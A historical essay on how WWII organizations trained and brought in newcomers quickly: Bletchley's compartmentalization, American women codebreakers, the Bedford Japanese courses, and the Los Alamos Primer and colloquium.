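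John Cairncross, a graduate of Trinity College, Cambridge, reached Bletchley in 1942 and passed decrypted German messages to the Soviets. Soviet intelligence had recruited him in 1936, soon after he joined the Foreign Office, as he admitted in a 1964 interview described in The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*. His Soviet controller encouraged him to get into the Government Code and Cypher School or the Secret Intelligence Service, according to Sigint Historian's *More Detail on Cairncross at Bletchley Park* (2025).

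John Cairncross's case is weak evidence against the old-boy network, though it is often used that way. The US Department of Defense (2015) says he came from a working-class family, placed first in the Civil Service examination, and arranged his own transfer on the strength of his languages when the army was about to take him. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* describes him as already in the army when Bletchley recruited him for his fluent German. An open competition would very likely have let him in too. His case does show that a Cambridge education and a Foreign Office career were not evidence of loyalty.

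Compartmentalization, the rule of telling people only what their task required, probably did more than careful selection to limit what a spy could take. Sigint Historian guesses that as few as 2 percent of the staff produced or handled finished intelligence. Cairncross was one of them, but most of what he passed to Moscow was fragments that arrived days or weeks late. The more serious leak was that Britain could break high-grade German ciphers and used machines to do it. The rule also made honest people less efficient. Knox is said to have asked how he could tell whether he needed to know something if he didn't know what it was.

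## American women recruited from colleges and schools as codebreakers

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States had a small codebreaking staff. The Army's Signal Intelligence Service had 331 people and the Navy's equivalent, OP-20-G, had 730, including those who protected American codes, according to *Sharing the Burden*, an NSA history (Wilcox, 1998). Industry and the fighting forces were competing for young men, so both codebreaking services recruited from women's colleges, and the Army also hired schoolteachers.

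### The Navy's course by mail

In September 1941 Rear Admiral Leigh Noyes asked Ada Comstock, the president of Radcliffe College, to choose students to train in codebreaking. He wanted "bright, close-mouthed native students" and thought a flair for languages or mathematics could help. Comstock took the request to six other women's colleges, according to Far Outliers' *The 1941 Boom in U.S. Codebreaking Jobs* (2021), an extract from Liza Mundy's book *Code Girls*. The Navy told the instructors that they needed no experience and would receive the answers to the problems. Students would take the course in their final year, then work for the Navy in Washington as civilians.

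Most of the students whom the colleges approached were in the top tenth of their class. Interviewers asked whether they liked puzzles and whether they were engaged to be married, because the Navy wanted people who would enjoy looking for patterns and were free to move. Loyalty mattered more than either quality. Captain Laurance Safford of OP-20-G wrote in January 1942 that he considered a recruit's skills only after establishing her integrity.

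At Wellesley College the class met once a week in the observatory, where lights at night would not look suspicious. According to Wellesley College's *Clandestine Classes, Classified Homework, and Oaths of Secrecy*, the students learned how often letters and combinations of letters occur in ordinary text, and studied the Vigenère square, a Renaissance method of disguising those frequencies. If the key word is BED, the sender moves the first letter of the message one place along the alphabet, the second four places and the third three, then starts again. Counting all the letters together helps a codebreaker little because it mixes three alphabets, but counting every third letter separately brings back the usual frequencies.

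Few of the teachers knew more about codebreaking than their students. At Goucher College in Baltimore, an English professor worked with a naval officer to teach ten women in a locked room, according to the college's *Goucher's Secret 'Code Girls' Helped End WWII*. At Smith College in Massachusetts, a zoologist and a botanist handed out the 12 lessons, checked that the work was complete and sent it to the Navy.

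Smith also has the best figures on how many students finished. Pell (2019) reports in *When We Went to War* that the college invited 65 seniors in early 1942, more than half called for an interview, and 24 had completed the course by that summer. Those 24 were 37 percent of the women invited and at most 73 percent of those who called. The dropout rate on the course was probably lower than these figures suggest, because the interviewers must have turned some women away. Another 43 students registered that autumn.

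### The Army's graduates and schoolteachers

The Army let the colleges do more of the choosing. In March 1942 its officers met representatives of about twenty colleges in Washington and offered each college a few jobs for graduating seniors, according to *Ann's War* (Sherman, 2019). Russell Sage College in New York State nominated Ann Caracristi, an English major who edited the student newspaper. The Army accepted her without an interview.

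In mid-1942 the Signal Intelligence Service moved to Arlington Hall, a former women's junior college in Virginia. According to DCist, it recruited public school teachers, many from the South. A unit of African American women also worked there. Winthrop College in South Carolina taught a course for the Army, and 33 of the 34 women who enrolled in 1943 received job offers, according to Winthrop University. The Army evidently needed people too badly to weed out weaker students through the course.

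Mundy argues that the jobs open to educated women had prepared them well for codebreaking. In Far Outliers' *U.S. Army vs. Navy Codebreaker Recruitment* (2021), another extract from the book, she credits teachers with close reading and languages, secretaries with record keeping, and musicians with an ability to follow patterns. Her argument is most convincing for librarians, because the Navy hired them to organize coded messages that nobody had filed. It is weaker for the others, because an Army unit history of 1944, which Sherman quotes, found that no particular background predicted ability. Some high school graduates were surprisingly good at difficult assignments, while some people with five or six years of specialized university training were "strangely limited".

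The total number of women is an estimate. CNN (2017) gives "some 10,000", while Wellesley College gives around 11,000 and says they were most of the American cryptology staff. Neither figure separates the Army from the Navy. CIA's *Code Girls*, a review of Mundy's book, gives 10,000 as the number of women to whom the Navy first wrote. This is probably a mistake, since Vassar College's *Cracking the Codes* reports that only 197 women from the seven colleges answered the first call to Washington.

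"Codebreaker" is also a loose term. By February 1944 nearly 3,000 members of the WAVES, the Navy's women's reserve, were working at its codebreaking center in Washington. Most of them operated bombes, machines that searched for the settings of the German Enigma.

### Work that beginners could do

In early 1942 the Army's codebreakers estimated that a recruit needed 12 months of training for elementary duties and two years or more for advanced ones. They could not wait that long. Solomon Kullback, one of the service's first four recruits, led the work on Japanese army codes, but hardly anyone under him had more than a few months' experience. He recalled that the job "had to be broken down into simple tasks".

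At Arlington Hall, new recruits sorted intercepted messages into related groups and "edited" them, which meant preparing the numbers for women who punched them onto cards. IBM machines then sorted and listed the cards so that more experienced staff could look for repeated groups and other patterns. Most of this work required care and a good memory more than theory. The Navy also had hundreds of jobs that required no training in cryptanalysis, and WAVES with suitable test scores went to them straight from boot camp. Others took a three-month course in codes at Smith College.

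The Japanese army and navy used additive codes, like the one students practised on at Bedford, and stripping off the additives took more skill. Codebreakers lined up messages in depth, so that each column shared one additive, and looked for a number that would leave valid code groups throughout the column when removed. A former codebreaker told an NSA interviewer that she could check her results because the digits of every true group in the code she worked on added up to a multiple of three.

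Suppose a column contains 60536, 98409 and 25994, and the codebreaker guesses that the additive is 58291. Subtracting it from each group without borrowing gives 12345, 40218 and 77703. Their digits add up to 15, 15 and 24, which are all divisible by three, so all three groups pass. With a wrong additive, each group has roughly one chance in three of passing, so a whole column of three would pass about once in 27 tries, and a column of ten about once in 59,000. A beginner could probably learn the arithmetic in a day, though guessing well must have taken practice.

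Marjorie "Jerry" Scott was a French major who had taken the Navy's course at Smith. After graduating in 1942, she joined civilians and naval men in a large room, looking for additives in the Japanese naval code. She seems to have started at once, but she gave no date for the first additive she found.

### Ann Caracristi and the Japanese address codes

Caracristi reached Washington in mid-June 1942 and joined a class of about 20. In Farley's *Oral History Interview* (1982), she recalled that the teacher, a former mathematics professor, was "exactly one lesson ahead of us". After four or five weeks, with the course half finished, the Army put her to work sorting and editing Japanese messages. She was doing useful work much sooner than the official estimate of a year. That estimate may still have been right for cryptanalysis, because she described her first months at Arlington Hall as "pretty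 clerical".

In the last three months of 1942, Caracristi moved to a section that worked on the addresses at the start of Japanese army messages. Wilma Berryman, who ran the section, noticed that her new English major "had an engineer's mind". Caracristi was soon leading a research team that tried to break into unsolved systems. Its only other member was Ben Hazzard, who had attended Harvard.

Japanese clerks had been using ordinary additives to disguise the addresses of army units. In December 1942 they added a step to the code of the Water Transport Command, which moved troops and supplies by sea. A clerk still took one digit from the codebook and one from the additive book, but now looked up the result in a ten-by-ten table, where the codebook digit gave the column and the additive digit gave the row. The digits 4 and 7, which had always made 1, now made whatever digit stood at that place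 in the table, so codebreakers could no longer strip an additive by subtraction without first reconstructing the table.

Joe Richard, an American soldier at a codebreaking center in Brisbane, found a weakness in the system. Each message contained a group that showed the receiving clerk where to start in the additive book. Richard noticed that the group's first digit was not random, and that the pattern changed after a few weeks. Two British codebreakers in Delhi independently discovered the same thing. Arlington Hall tried to confirm it by machine but failed because the staff had combined messages from too many weeks, which hid the pattern. This was much the same mistake as counting all the letters of a Vigenère message together. Richard divided the messages into three-week periods, and the pattern reappeared.

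Working from these findings, Caracristi and Hazzard realized that the Japanese had also used a table on the addresses. By 7 April 1943 both Arlington Hall and Brisbane had reconstructed complete tables. Caracristi later said that she and Hazzard saw them first, but Sherman thinks Delhi may have been a week or two ahead. Caracristi also remembered Kullback helping them with the last step.

Even so, she was clearly doing original research less than ten months after she arrived, and she may have begun working independently several months earlier. The work required her to notice digits that occurred too often and patiently test one explanation after another. She had about a week's instruction in Japanese, but the work didn't require much of it.

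The Army's section for these codes started with four people in April 1942. Its first success came that September, when it began to solve the code numbers for Japanese radio stations and so to map the Japanese army's networks. It sent out its first translations of Water Transport messages in early June 1943, nearly fourteen months after it started. By that autumn Arlington Hall was translating or summarizing more than 6,000 of them a month, and American submarines used the information to find convoys.

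### Genevieve Grotjan and Purple

Genevieve Grotjan joined the Army's codebreakers through a civil service mathematics test, before the United States entered the war. She was calculating pensions for railroad employees when her score caught the attention of William Friedman, who led the Signal Intelligence Service. He interviewed her, and in October 1939 she joined the team working on Purple, the cipher machine that protected Japan's most important diplomatic messages, according to DVIDS's *Genevieve Grotjan Feinstein Resigns from the Army Security Agency (1 MAY 1947)*. Friedman used the test to find a very able candidate he didn't know, and Bletchley might have found others like her by testing its candidates.

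By April 1939 the team had discovered that Purple split the alphabet into a group of six letters and a group of twenty, and enciphered each group separately. They soon worked out the table for the group of six, but 18 months later they still had not solved the group of twenty (Christensen, 2022).

On 20 September 1940, while comparing enciphered text with its plain text, Grotjan saw that she "could fit several enciphering sequences in proper intervals", as quoted in Northern Kentucky University's *Genevieve Grotjan's Discovery*. This meant that the encipherment changed in an orderly way as the machine moved from one letter to the next, which confirmed how its moving parts advanced. To see this, she had to keep many fragments in mind and know which coincidences would reveal something about a machine that nobody on the team had ever seen.

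Leo Rosen, the team's engineer, had already realized that telephone switches could imitate the machine. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *1940* (2024) says his copy was decrypting messages by 27 September, while the Marshall Foundation's *Marshall & PURPLE* (2016) dates the first deciphered message to 25 September. Eleven months is an upper limit on the time Grotjan took to start working independently, because nobody seems to have recorded her first useful task. Messages became readable within a week of her discovery in large part because of the team's earlier work.

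### Promotion and its limits

Kullback and the other leaders at Arlington Hall regularly moved people with some experience to harder tasks and gave the routine ones to newer arrivals. They did this partly to keep the experienced workers, who felt entitled to more interesting work once they had mastered message handling. Promising people were easy to notice, since there was little bureaucracy and Kullback came straight to the desk of anyone who had solved something. Beginners could also change the routine. Jeanne Cocroft, another newcomer, realized that the staff were punching cards for duplicate messages and found a way to remove the duplicates first.

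An internal assessment in early 1944 found that people had become so specialized that some lacked broader knowledge of codes, and that some felt capable of more than their jobs required. Coordination was also poor. Caracristi recalled that her group had spent time attacking the address problem the hard way while Berryman, working separately, already had half the answer.

Secrecy also led to mistakes. The women who operated the Navy's bombes did not know what the machines were for, and one day somebody threw away a correct solution. The officer in charge stopped work for about ten minutes, stood on a chair and told them they were attacking an enemy cipher.

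### Studying before or after arrival

Scott appears to have become useful faster than Caracristi, but only because she had done her training at college. She had worked through up to 12 lessons in the evenings, while Caracristi spent four or five weeks in a full-time class. The Navy's course ran during months when the students were not yet free to work, and the Navy lost very little when a student gave up.

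Mailing recruits a textbook was not enough to train them. The Army had sent Friedman's *Elements of Cryptanalysis* to Caracristi before she graduated, but she was busy and doubted that she had paid it much attention. The Navy's students had weekly meetings and problems to hand in, which probably mattered more than their teachers' knowledge of codes. Security officers also used the weeks of the Army's class to check the recruits' backgrounds.

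Nobody seems to have compared the results of the two methods. In July 1942 Commander John Redman, the head of OP-20-G, asked Smith for as many graduates as it could send and wrote of "our dependence on you". That suggests the first graduates were useful, although he was so short of staff that he might have asked anyway.

Naval training then interrupted the women's work. That autumn the Navy accepted 59 of OP-20-G's civilian women as officer candidates and planned to send most of them away together for at least a month. OP-20-G asked for smaller groups six weeks apart, and the Navy agreed to space the groups several weeks apart.

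## Teaching Japanese in five to eighteen months

Ann Caracristi could work on Japanese address codes after about a week's instruction in the language, but translating the messages required far more training. When Japan entered the war in December 1941, Britain had very few people who could translate them. Language experts thought training more translators would take at least three years, according to the NSA's *Brigadier John Tiltman* (2007). Spero (2015), in *Donald Russell at Bletchley Park*, gives two years as the accepted minimum, and MK Heritage's *Japanese Code School* gives five years to train a linguist fully. These estimates probably assume different levels of skill. John Tiltman thought six months would be enough, and his first class finished in under five months.

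MK Heritage attributes the five-year estimate to London's School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS), then the only British university institution that taught Japanese. Kornicki (2018), in *Frank Daniels' report on the wartime Japanese courses at SOAS*, describes how SOAS tried and failed to persuade the government to start training people well before the war with Japan, so it would be unfair to take the estimate as a sign of complacency. The letters he cites go back to January 1939, and a three-year course that began then would have produced its first linguists within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

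### Tiltman's case for six months

In 1933 Tiltman solved a cipher that Japan's military attachés had used since 1927. He found languages hard to learn, but he had taught himself enough Japanese for the work. Two retired consuls general who knew the language well had tried before him and failed. MK Heritage says Tiltman needed six months to learn enough for the attachés' codes. He argued that translators at Bletchley would not have to speak Japanese, and that military messages used a limited vocabulary and repeated the same phrases.

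Tiltman also had reason to value care above fluency. In 1925, when he was working in India, the British intercepted a message from the Soviet ambassador in Afghanistan. The translator thought the ambassador was asking what Moscow planned to do "with a view to the occupation of Waziristan", a frontier region that Britain considered its own, which suggested that Soviet troops might be coming. Tiltman's Russian was worse than the translator's, but he checked the message and found that it said "in view of the occupation". The ambassador was asking how to react to a British expedition that was already there.

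On advice, Tiltman looked for students with scholarships in classics. Most science and modern language students had already left for war work, but nobody had yet thought of a use for classicists, so he could choose from the best. A. D. Lindsay, the Master of Balliol College, Oxford, and Martin Charlesworth, the President of St John's College, Cambridge, helped him find them. Wilson (2018), in *Lloyd-Jones, Peter Hugh Jefferd, 1922-2009*, writes that the Oxford students had done well in recent examinations and that the Cambridge ones were "less carefully selected".

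Tiltman interviewed candidates himself. Hugh Melinsky, a Cambridge classicist, recalled in *A Code-breaker's Tale* that Tiltman asked whether he played chess, did crosswords or could read music. Julius Gould, a classics scholar at Balliol, had a similar interview of about half an hour, according to Bletchley Park's *Professor Samuel Julius Gould* (2020). Neither man mentioned a test of his ability to learn languages, but a scholarship in Latin and Greek was already good evidence of it.

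### Oswald Tuck's classes at Bedford

The teacher, Oswald Tuck, was a 65-year-old retired naval instructor with no university degree. He had started teaching himself Japanese in 1900, when his ship visited Japan, and later translated a confidential Japanese history of the Russo-Japanese War. From 1939 he worked as a censor, checking the reports that Japanese journalists in London sent home. Britain interned the journalists in December 1941, which left Tuck without a job. He met Tiltman on 22 December and began teaching on 2 February 1942, in a room above a gas company's showroom in Bedford.

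Tuck designed the course and owned its few textbooks and dictionaries. He taught the formal military Japanese that his students would find in decrypted messages. He taught almost no conversation beyond the greeting he expected the class to stand and give him.

Written Japanese combines Chinese characters with two sets of about fifty syllable signs each. The decrypts came in Roman letters, but translators had to know the characters to look words up in a Japanese dictionary. Maurice Wiles, one of the students, remembered learning about a thousand characters. Spero says the students also learned a thousand military and diplomatic terms.

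The Roman letters came in blocks, so the translator had to decide where each word began and ended. Foreign names were hard to recognize, such as Wiles's example of "CHI-YA-A-CHI-RU" for Churchill. Many Japanese words also sound alike. *Kōkai*, for example, can mean a voyage, making something public, or regret, but in a message about a convoy it almost certainly means a voyage. Keeping to military subjects therefore gave students fewer words to learn and made it easier to choose between words that sound alike.

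Melinsky joined a class of thirty on 31 August 1943. The students had lessons from nine to five on weekdays and on Saturday mornings, and learned a dozen or so new words and characters every evening. They even worked on Christmas morning.

The first course ended on 27 June 1942, and its 22 men and one woman went to several sections of Bletchley and to its London branch. Some later worked in Colombo, Delhi and Mauritius. The results were so much better than expected that Bletchley recruited a second class, which started in August. More than 220 students, including nine women, took one of the eleven courses. The last began in May 1945 and finished after the war ended.

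Tuck's best students soon became teachers. Eric Ceadel, who had graduated in classics in 1941, joined the first class. He was helping Tuck by the second course, about six months after his own first lesson, and became an instructor that November (Bowring, 1998, *Fifty years of Japanese at Cambridge*). When Gould took the course, another former student, David Hawkes, did most of the teaching. Keeping Ceadel at Bedford deprived Bletchley of a very good translator, but he helped to train about 200 others. Students could probably start teaching so soon because the syllabus was small. An able student could know all of it after one course, even though he had never been to Japan and could hardly hold a conversation in Japanese.

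### Courses in London and the United States

SOAS began its own wartime courses in May 1942. Its first students were schoolboys from all over Britain, who lived at Dulwich College in south London and became known as the Dulwich Boys. They learned to read, write and speak Japanese, with some military terms at the end. Servicemen trained as either interpreters or translators, because the organizers thought it too difficult to teach both speaking and reading in the time available, according to the BBC's *How the UK found Japanese speakers in a hurry in WW2*. In 1943 seven members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force took what SOAS describes as an intensive course in military terms and documents, without even greetings, and then went to Bletchley.

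| Course | Length | Students and how the organizers chose them | Work the course prepared them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedford | Just under 5 months, later about 6 | Mostly classics students from Oxford and Cambridge, in classes of about 20 to 30 | Translating decrypted military messages |
| SOAS, Dulwich Boys | 18 months | Schoolboys from across Britain | General reading, writing and speaking |
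| SOAS, servicemen | 6 months to just over a year | Members of the armed forces | Either translating or interrogating prisoners |
| SOAS, servicewomen | 6 months (3 for one student) | Seven women from the air force | Reading military documents |
| British listening course | 11 weeks | Beginners from the forces | Monitoring spoken radio messages |
| US Navy, Boulder, Colorado | About a year | Top college students, many with Latin, Greek or modern languages | Translating documents and interrogating prisoners |
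| US Army, Minnesota | 6 months at first | Mainly Japanese Americans | Interrogating prisoners and reading captured papers |

The US Navy selected candidates much as Tiltman did. According to a CIA review of Kornicki's book *Eavesdropping on the Emperor*, a senior officer would accept a candidate who knew no Japanese if he belonged to Phi Beta Kappa, a society for the best American college students. The British thought well enough of the school at Boulder to send five naval officers there.

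The US Army's course is a poor guide to how quickly beginners learn, because many of its students had heard Japanese at home since childhood. One American veteran wrote in American Heritage that it would have been ludicrous for him to question an exhausted infantryman who spoke a regional dialect, or to try to read the scribbled notes in a soldier's pocket. The Army gave this work mainly to Japanese Americans. Almost everyone who had started Japanese only after Pearl Harbor translated documents at large collection centers.

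Failure seems to have been most common on the listening course. One of its instructors said that after the fifth week students were "either carried away screaming or they're nipponified", meaning turned Japanese. The remark was a joke and gives no failure rate, but the CIA review says that many British students of Japanese could not cope with the pressure. Bedford seems to have lost few people, if any, from its first class. Its students had already shown that they could learn difficult languages, so a low dropout rate there is weak evidence of how ordinary recruits would have managed.

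### What Bedford's graduates could do

The new translators needed more training before they could do useful work. Hugh Lloyd-Jones, a classicist in the first class, spent a few weeks at the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Economic Warfare in London after leaving Bedford. Others took a short codebreaking course. With this training, most of the translators probably needed six months or more from their first lesson to their first useful task. Melinsky arrived in Brisbane in early May 1944, about eight months after he began at Bedford. By mid-June he was in a unit near Darwin that handled more than a hundred messages a day.

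Some graduates had to help break ciphers as well as translate. In the attachés' cipher, the clerk wrote common phrases as pairs of letters, such as AB for "west". He placed the pairs in a grid, read the letters off in columns and then disguised them with a further series of letters, much as other clerks added digits to a numerical code. Wiles recalled that he and his colleagues "felt pretty ill-equipped" because none of the characters they had learned appeared on the page. Donald Russell, who took the third course, was mainly a translator, but he spent many hours reconstructing the added letters on huge sheets of paper. The codebreakers needed his help because nobody could do this well without some knowledge of Japanese.

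The graduates also came across words that nobody had taught them. In August 1945 Melinsky had to translate a Japanese news report about Hiroshima for General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied commander in the southwest Pacific. It described the weapon as a *shingata bakudan*. *Shingata* was not in his dictionary, but he worked out that the phrase meant "new-type bomb". He was not completely sure until he saw a television program fifty years later.

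Not everyone reached this standard. Early in 1945 Lloyd-Jones was translating decrypts at a corps headquarters in Burma. He found the officer who was supposed to share the work "useless" and did it all himself. One of the messages gave the route and timing of a Japanese force, which Gurkha troops ambushed. Lloyd-Jones was clearly working independently by then, but he had been doing the job for more than two years.

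Critics complained that Bedford's graduates could not speak Japanese and missed its finer shades of meaning. Tiltman generally let this pass, because he had never intended to teach either skill. By contrast, when the head of army intelligence in India visited SOAS in September 1944, the teachers there were glad to hear favorable reports of their students but asked for specific criticisms that could help them improve the courses. The missing skills did limit where Bedford's graduates could work, since a translator who could not speak Japanese could not question prisoners.

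Several veterans doubted that their work at Bletchley had mattered. Michael Loewe, who worked on Japanese codes there, called its value "highly questionable". Another graduate, Hugh Denham, heard in 1942 that Bletchley received only 40 of the thousand or so Japanese naval messages the Allies intercepted each day. Most of the decryption took place in Washington, Melbourne and Kilindini in Kenya. These complaints are mainly about where the messages went, so they are weak evidence that the training was poor. Denham found the work much more satisfying at Kilindini and Colombo. The attaché messages were sometimes valuable too. In the spring of 1944, Japanese officials in Berlin toured the German defenses on the French coast and reported what they saw to Tokyo.

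### How five months replaced several years

The courses took fewer months partly because students worked longer hours each week. If Melinsky's class had an hour for lunch and worked for three hours on Saturdays, it spent about 38 hours a week in lessons. At that rate Tuck's first course, which lasted nearly 21 weeks, had almost 800 hours of teaching. With an hour or two of study each evening, the total would be around 1,000 hours.

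William Skillend, whom Ceadel had taught in 1944, studied Japanese at Cambridge after the war. He remembered two hours of class and two hours of preparation on most days in term, with 28 weeks of vacation a year. At five days a week, that is about 480 hours a year, or 1,440 over three years. Bedford's students put in about two-thirds of the hours of a three-year degree in less than five months. If the experts were thinking of university years, much of the difference between their estimate and Tiltman's came from the short hours and long vacations at university.

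They may have been thinking of the armed forces' language officers instead. Before the war the forces had sent a few officers to Japan for up to three years to learn the language. These men presumably studied close to full time and heard Japanese every day, so Bedford could not have caught up with them by working longer hours and had to teach less.

The London courses are the best evidence of how much time a narrower syllabus saved. At the same school, the Dulwich Boys took 18 months to learn general Japanese, while most of the servicewomen spent six months on military documents. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have differed in ability and hours of work, and they didn't take the same examination. But dropping speech and general reading seems to have cut the time by about two-thirds, without anyone having to learn faster. Tiltman's classicists at Bedford very likely did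 learn faster than most people would have, though nobody knows by how much because the school never taught its course to an ordinary group of recruits.

A narrow course left some things to be learned later. Skillend had only read Japanese in telegraph-style messages, written in Roman letters from left to right. When he met a Japanese book at Cambridge, he had to learn that the title was on what he thought of as the back cover and that the text ran in columns from right to left. But he had learned a good deal from the army, and at the end of his first year he finished the examination papers in less than half the time allowed.

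## Bringing newcomers up to date at Los Alamos: the Primer and open meetings

The classicists at Bedford needed months of lessons because they began with no Japanese. By contrast, most of the scientists who reached Los Alamos in the spring of 1943 were already nuclear physicists, and many had spent the previous year working on pieces of the bomb problem at their own universities. They mainly lacked each other's results, because security rules generally confined each university group to its own part of the work. Robert Serber, assistant to the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave five lectures in the first half of April to share those results.

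### The lectures and the *Primer*

About fifty people attended Robert Serber's lectures, according to Spivey (2023) in *The Los Alamos Primer*. Carpenters and plumbers were still working near the reading room where he spoke. When Serber mentioned a "bomb", Oppenheimer sent a colleague up with a note asking him to say "gadget" instead, in case the workmen overheard. Serber kept the lectures short because his listeners were still setting up their equipment. At the end of each day, he and Edward Condon, the associate director, wrote up the lecture and added to it, according to Seidel in *New weapons Laboratory gives birth to the "gadget"*. These write-ups became the *Los Alamos Primer*, the laboratory's first technical report. It was 24 pages long according to Spivey, and 26 according to the Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*.

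Serber began with the goal, "to produce a practical military weapon in the form of a bomb" powered by a nuclear chain reaction. He then covered the energy that fission releases, how a chain reaction grows, the materials that might sustain one, how much material a bomb would need, ways to bring that amount together quickly enough, and the damage to expect.

The basic physics was well established, but many of the quantities were estimates. Some of Serber's values were too low and others too high, and Seidel notes that the errors canceled out. The laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), attributes the accuracy of his early results partly to luck, because many of his assumptions were rough guesses. He did less well at predicting the damage, overlooking the fireball, which caused 20 to 30 percent of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

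The official history's chapter *Technical Review to August 1944* notes that in April 1943 there was still a small chance that experiments would rule out an efficient explosion altogether. John Lestone, a scientist at the present-day laboratory, was therefore too generous when he told Spivey that "They knew it all in 1943."

### From open questions to a work plan

Serber ended with the experiments that had to come next. The staff needed to measure how neutrons behaved in various materials, solve the engineering problem of assembling the weapon, and develop ways to experiment with larger amounts of fissionable material. In the second half of April they turned this list into a detailed program at a series of conferences, which consultants from Chicago and the Rad Lab also attended.

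For example, nobody had measured how many neutrons plutonium gives off when it fissions. If the number had been too low, the enormous plutonium factories would have been a waste, so the physicists planned to measure it first.

| Part of the work | Position in April 1943 | What the staff planned |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Sound in outline, but dependent on poorly measured quantities | Refine the predictions as new measurements came in |
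| Experimental physics | Some good measurements of uranium, very few of plutonium | Measure plutonium's neutrons first, then fill the other gaps |
| Chemistry and metallurgy | No decision on which material to use, or in what form | Develop ways to detect tiny amounts of impurity |
| Ordnance (weapon engineering) | Hardly any staff | Build a test range and hire or train people |

The production schedule determined the order of the work. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the laboratory had about two years before the factories could deliver enough material for a bomb, and after that every month of delay would count as a loss to the war. The staff therefore made some measurements early because other decisions depended on the results, even though the work was very difficult and would have been easier and more reliable later.

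It was also fairly clear who should do what, because the groups had brought their own equipment. A team from Princeton had gone to Harvard to learn to run its cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, before taking it apart and shipping it to New Mexico. A group from Wisconsin brought two accelerators of another kind.

The plan also showed which specialists were missing. On 10 May a reviewing committee approved the nuclear physics, the most advanced part of the program, but recommended starting the ordnance work as soon as possible and purifying plutonium at Los Alamos. It estimated that the ordnance work would need twice as many people as the laboratory had planned for.

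Newcomers could also challenge the plan. In his lectures, Serber favored a gun that would fire one piece of fissionable material into another. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist from the Bureau of Standards, preferred implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the material from all sides. In late April he presented the first serious theoretical analysis of the method, and the laboratory began to investigate it almost immediately. Neddermeyer was working independently within weeks of the laboratory's opening, though he was an experienced scientist and almost alone in thinking implosion the better method.

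When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr first visited Los Alamos in December 1943, he found that urgent practical problems had drawn the physicists away from studying fission itself, which made some of their predictions unreliable. His interest led to new experiments that cleared up several basic questions about fission.

### How much credit the *Primer* deserves

Much of what Serber taught came from a conference Oppenheimer held in Berkeley in the summer of 1942. Serber, Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and a few other theorists reviewed the American and British work on the bomb, found no large gaps in it, and concluded that building a bomb would take a major scientific and technical effort. University groups then spent nine months adding measurements. The *Primer* made this knowledge easy to pass on, but most of the problem had been defined before Los Alamos opened. Bethe and Teller, who both went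 on to lead theoretical work there, would have known what to do next without the lectures.

The same is true of many of the experimenters. Groups from California, Minnesota, Wisconsin, Stanford and Purdue had already been working under Oppenheimer and had made some of the measurements Serber summarized. They brought their projects with them, so their quick start is mostly evidence that Los Alamos inherited a large core of existing work. Emilio Segrè's group took its first measurements in Berkeley that April and May, before moving.

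The *Primer* was probably most useful to people who came from other fields, such as radar, ballistics and metallurgy, and to scientists who arrived later. The laboratory's scientific staff eventually grew about as large as the Rad Lab's, and only about 4 percent of them could have heard the lectures. By January 1945 the library held 6,090 technical reports. A new scientist could read the *Primer* in an evening and get some idea of which reports mattered. Nobody seems to have recorded how much time this saved.

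The Linda Hall Library says that every newcomer got a copy of the Primer. Spivey says the laboratory gave it to incoming scientists, which is more plausible because the laboratory restricted access to secret documents and most of its later recruits were not scientists.

The *Primer* also could not teach subjects that nobody at the laboratory knew well. The early staff were mostly nuclear physicists with little experience in fluid dynamics, which was essential to understanding implosion. Hawkins and colleagues describe the staff's work on the subject as too formal and mathematical, and credit the consultants John von Neumann and Geoffrey Taylor with most of the simple physical insights. Handling plutonium safely required separate instruction. When the first quantities arrived in early 1944, the health group lectured on its dangers, and new members of the chemistry division received a safety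 handbook.

### The dispute over compartmentalization

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, required compartmentalization throughout the project, so factory workers did their jobs without knowing what they were making. He wanted the same rule inside Los Alamos. Sharing information only with those who needed it was normal military practice, and it limited what a spy or a careless talker could give away. Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project, which may also have made the rule seem natural to him.

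The scientists argued that nobody could say in advance what a researcher needed to know. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to solve problems together, and many of those problems would appear only as the work progressed. Many of the recruits had worked on other secret war projects and thought that compartmentalization had harmed those projects. They had some bargaining power, because Oppenheimer needed them and the best scientists already had other war work. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* reports that Groves had also planned to put them in uniform, but backed down when many objected.

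The army and the scientists agreed that staff could talk openly inside the laboratory but would be isolated from everyone outside it. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), from Groves and his scientific adviser, James Conant, made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff, which kept the army from controlling what the scientists told one another. In return, the staff lived behind guarded fences, and until the autumn of 1944 they could not travel outside the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Censors began reading their mail in December 1943.

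By June 1943 Oppenheimer had ruled that people could read any document that would help them work better or keep secrets better. He did not restrict conversation, though he urged people to think before they spoke. By early 1945, roughly 600 of the library's reports, about a tenth of the total, were in circulation each week.

In May 1943 the laboratory also started a weekly colloquium, where scientists discussed progress and problems across the whole laboratory. Bethe had suggested it, and Teller was in charge. Groves objected that it was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people would guard secrets more carefully if they understood why secrecy mattered, and that the meetings were good for morale. Groves let the colloquium continue but limited it to staff with scientific degrees or equivalent training, which shut out most technicians. He also banned discussion of production schedules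 and of engineering details from other sites, according to the Department of Energy and Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*.

Hawkins and colleagues admit that the colloquium was hard to justify on technical grounds alone. Scientists got most of their technical information from group meetings, informal conversations and written reports, and colloquium speakers sometimes left out numbers for security reasons. Its main value was to give people a sense of working on the same problem. This assessment is believable because it concedes a point to Groves, but David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime part of the history, was not neutral, since he had helped to run the laboratory's security.

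Groves's rules still applied between sites, where the harm they did is easier to see. Condon resigned on 26 April, less than two weeks after Serber's last lecture. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization was making him do a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back". That summer the laboratory's governing board said sensible scheduling was impossible because the estimates of when material would arrive were so vague and contradictory. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the factories at Oak Ridge until November.

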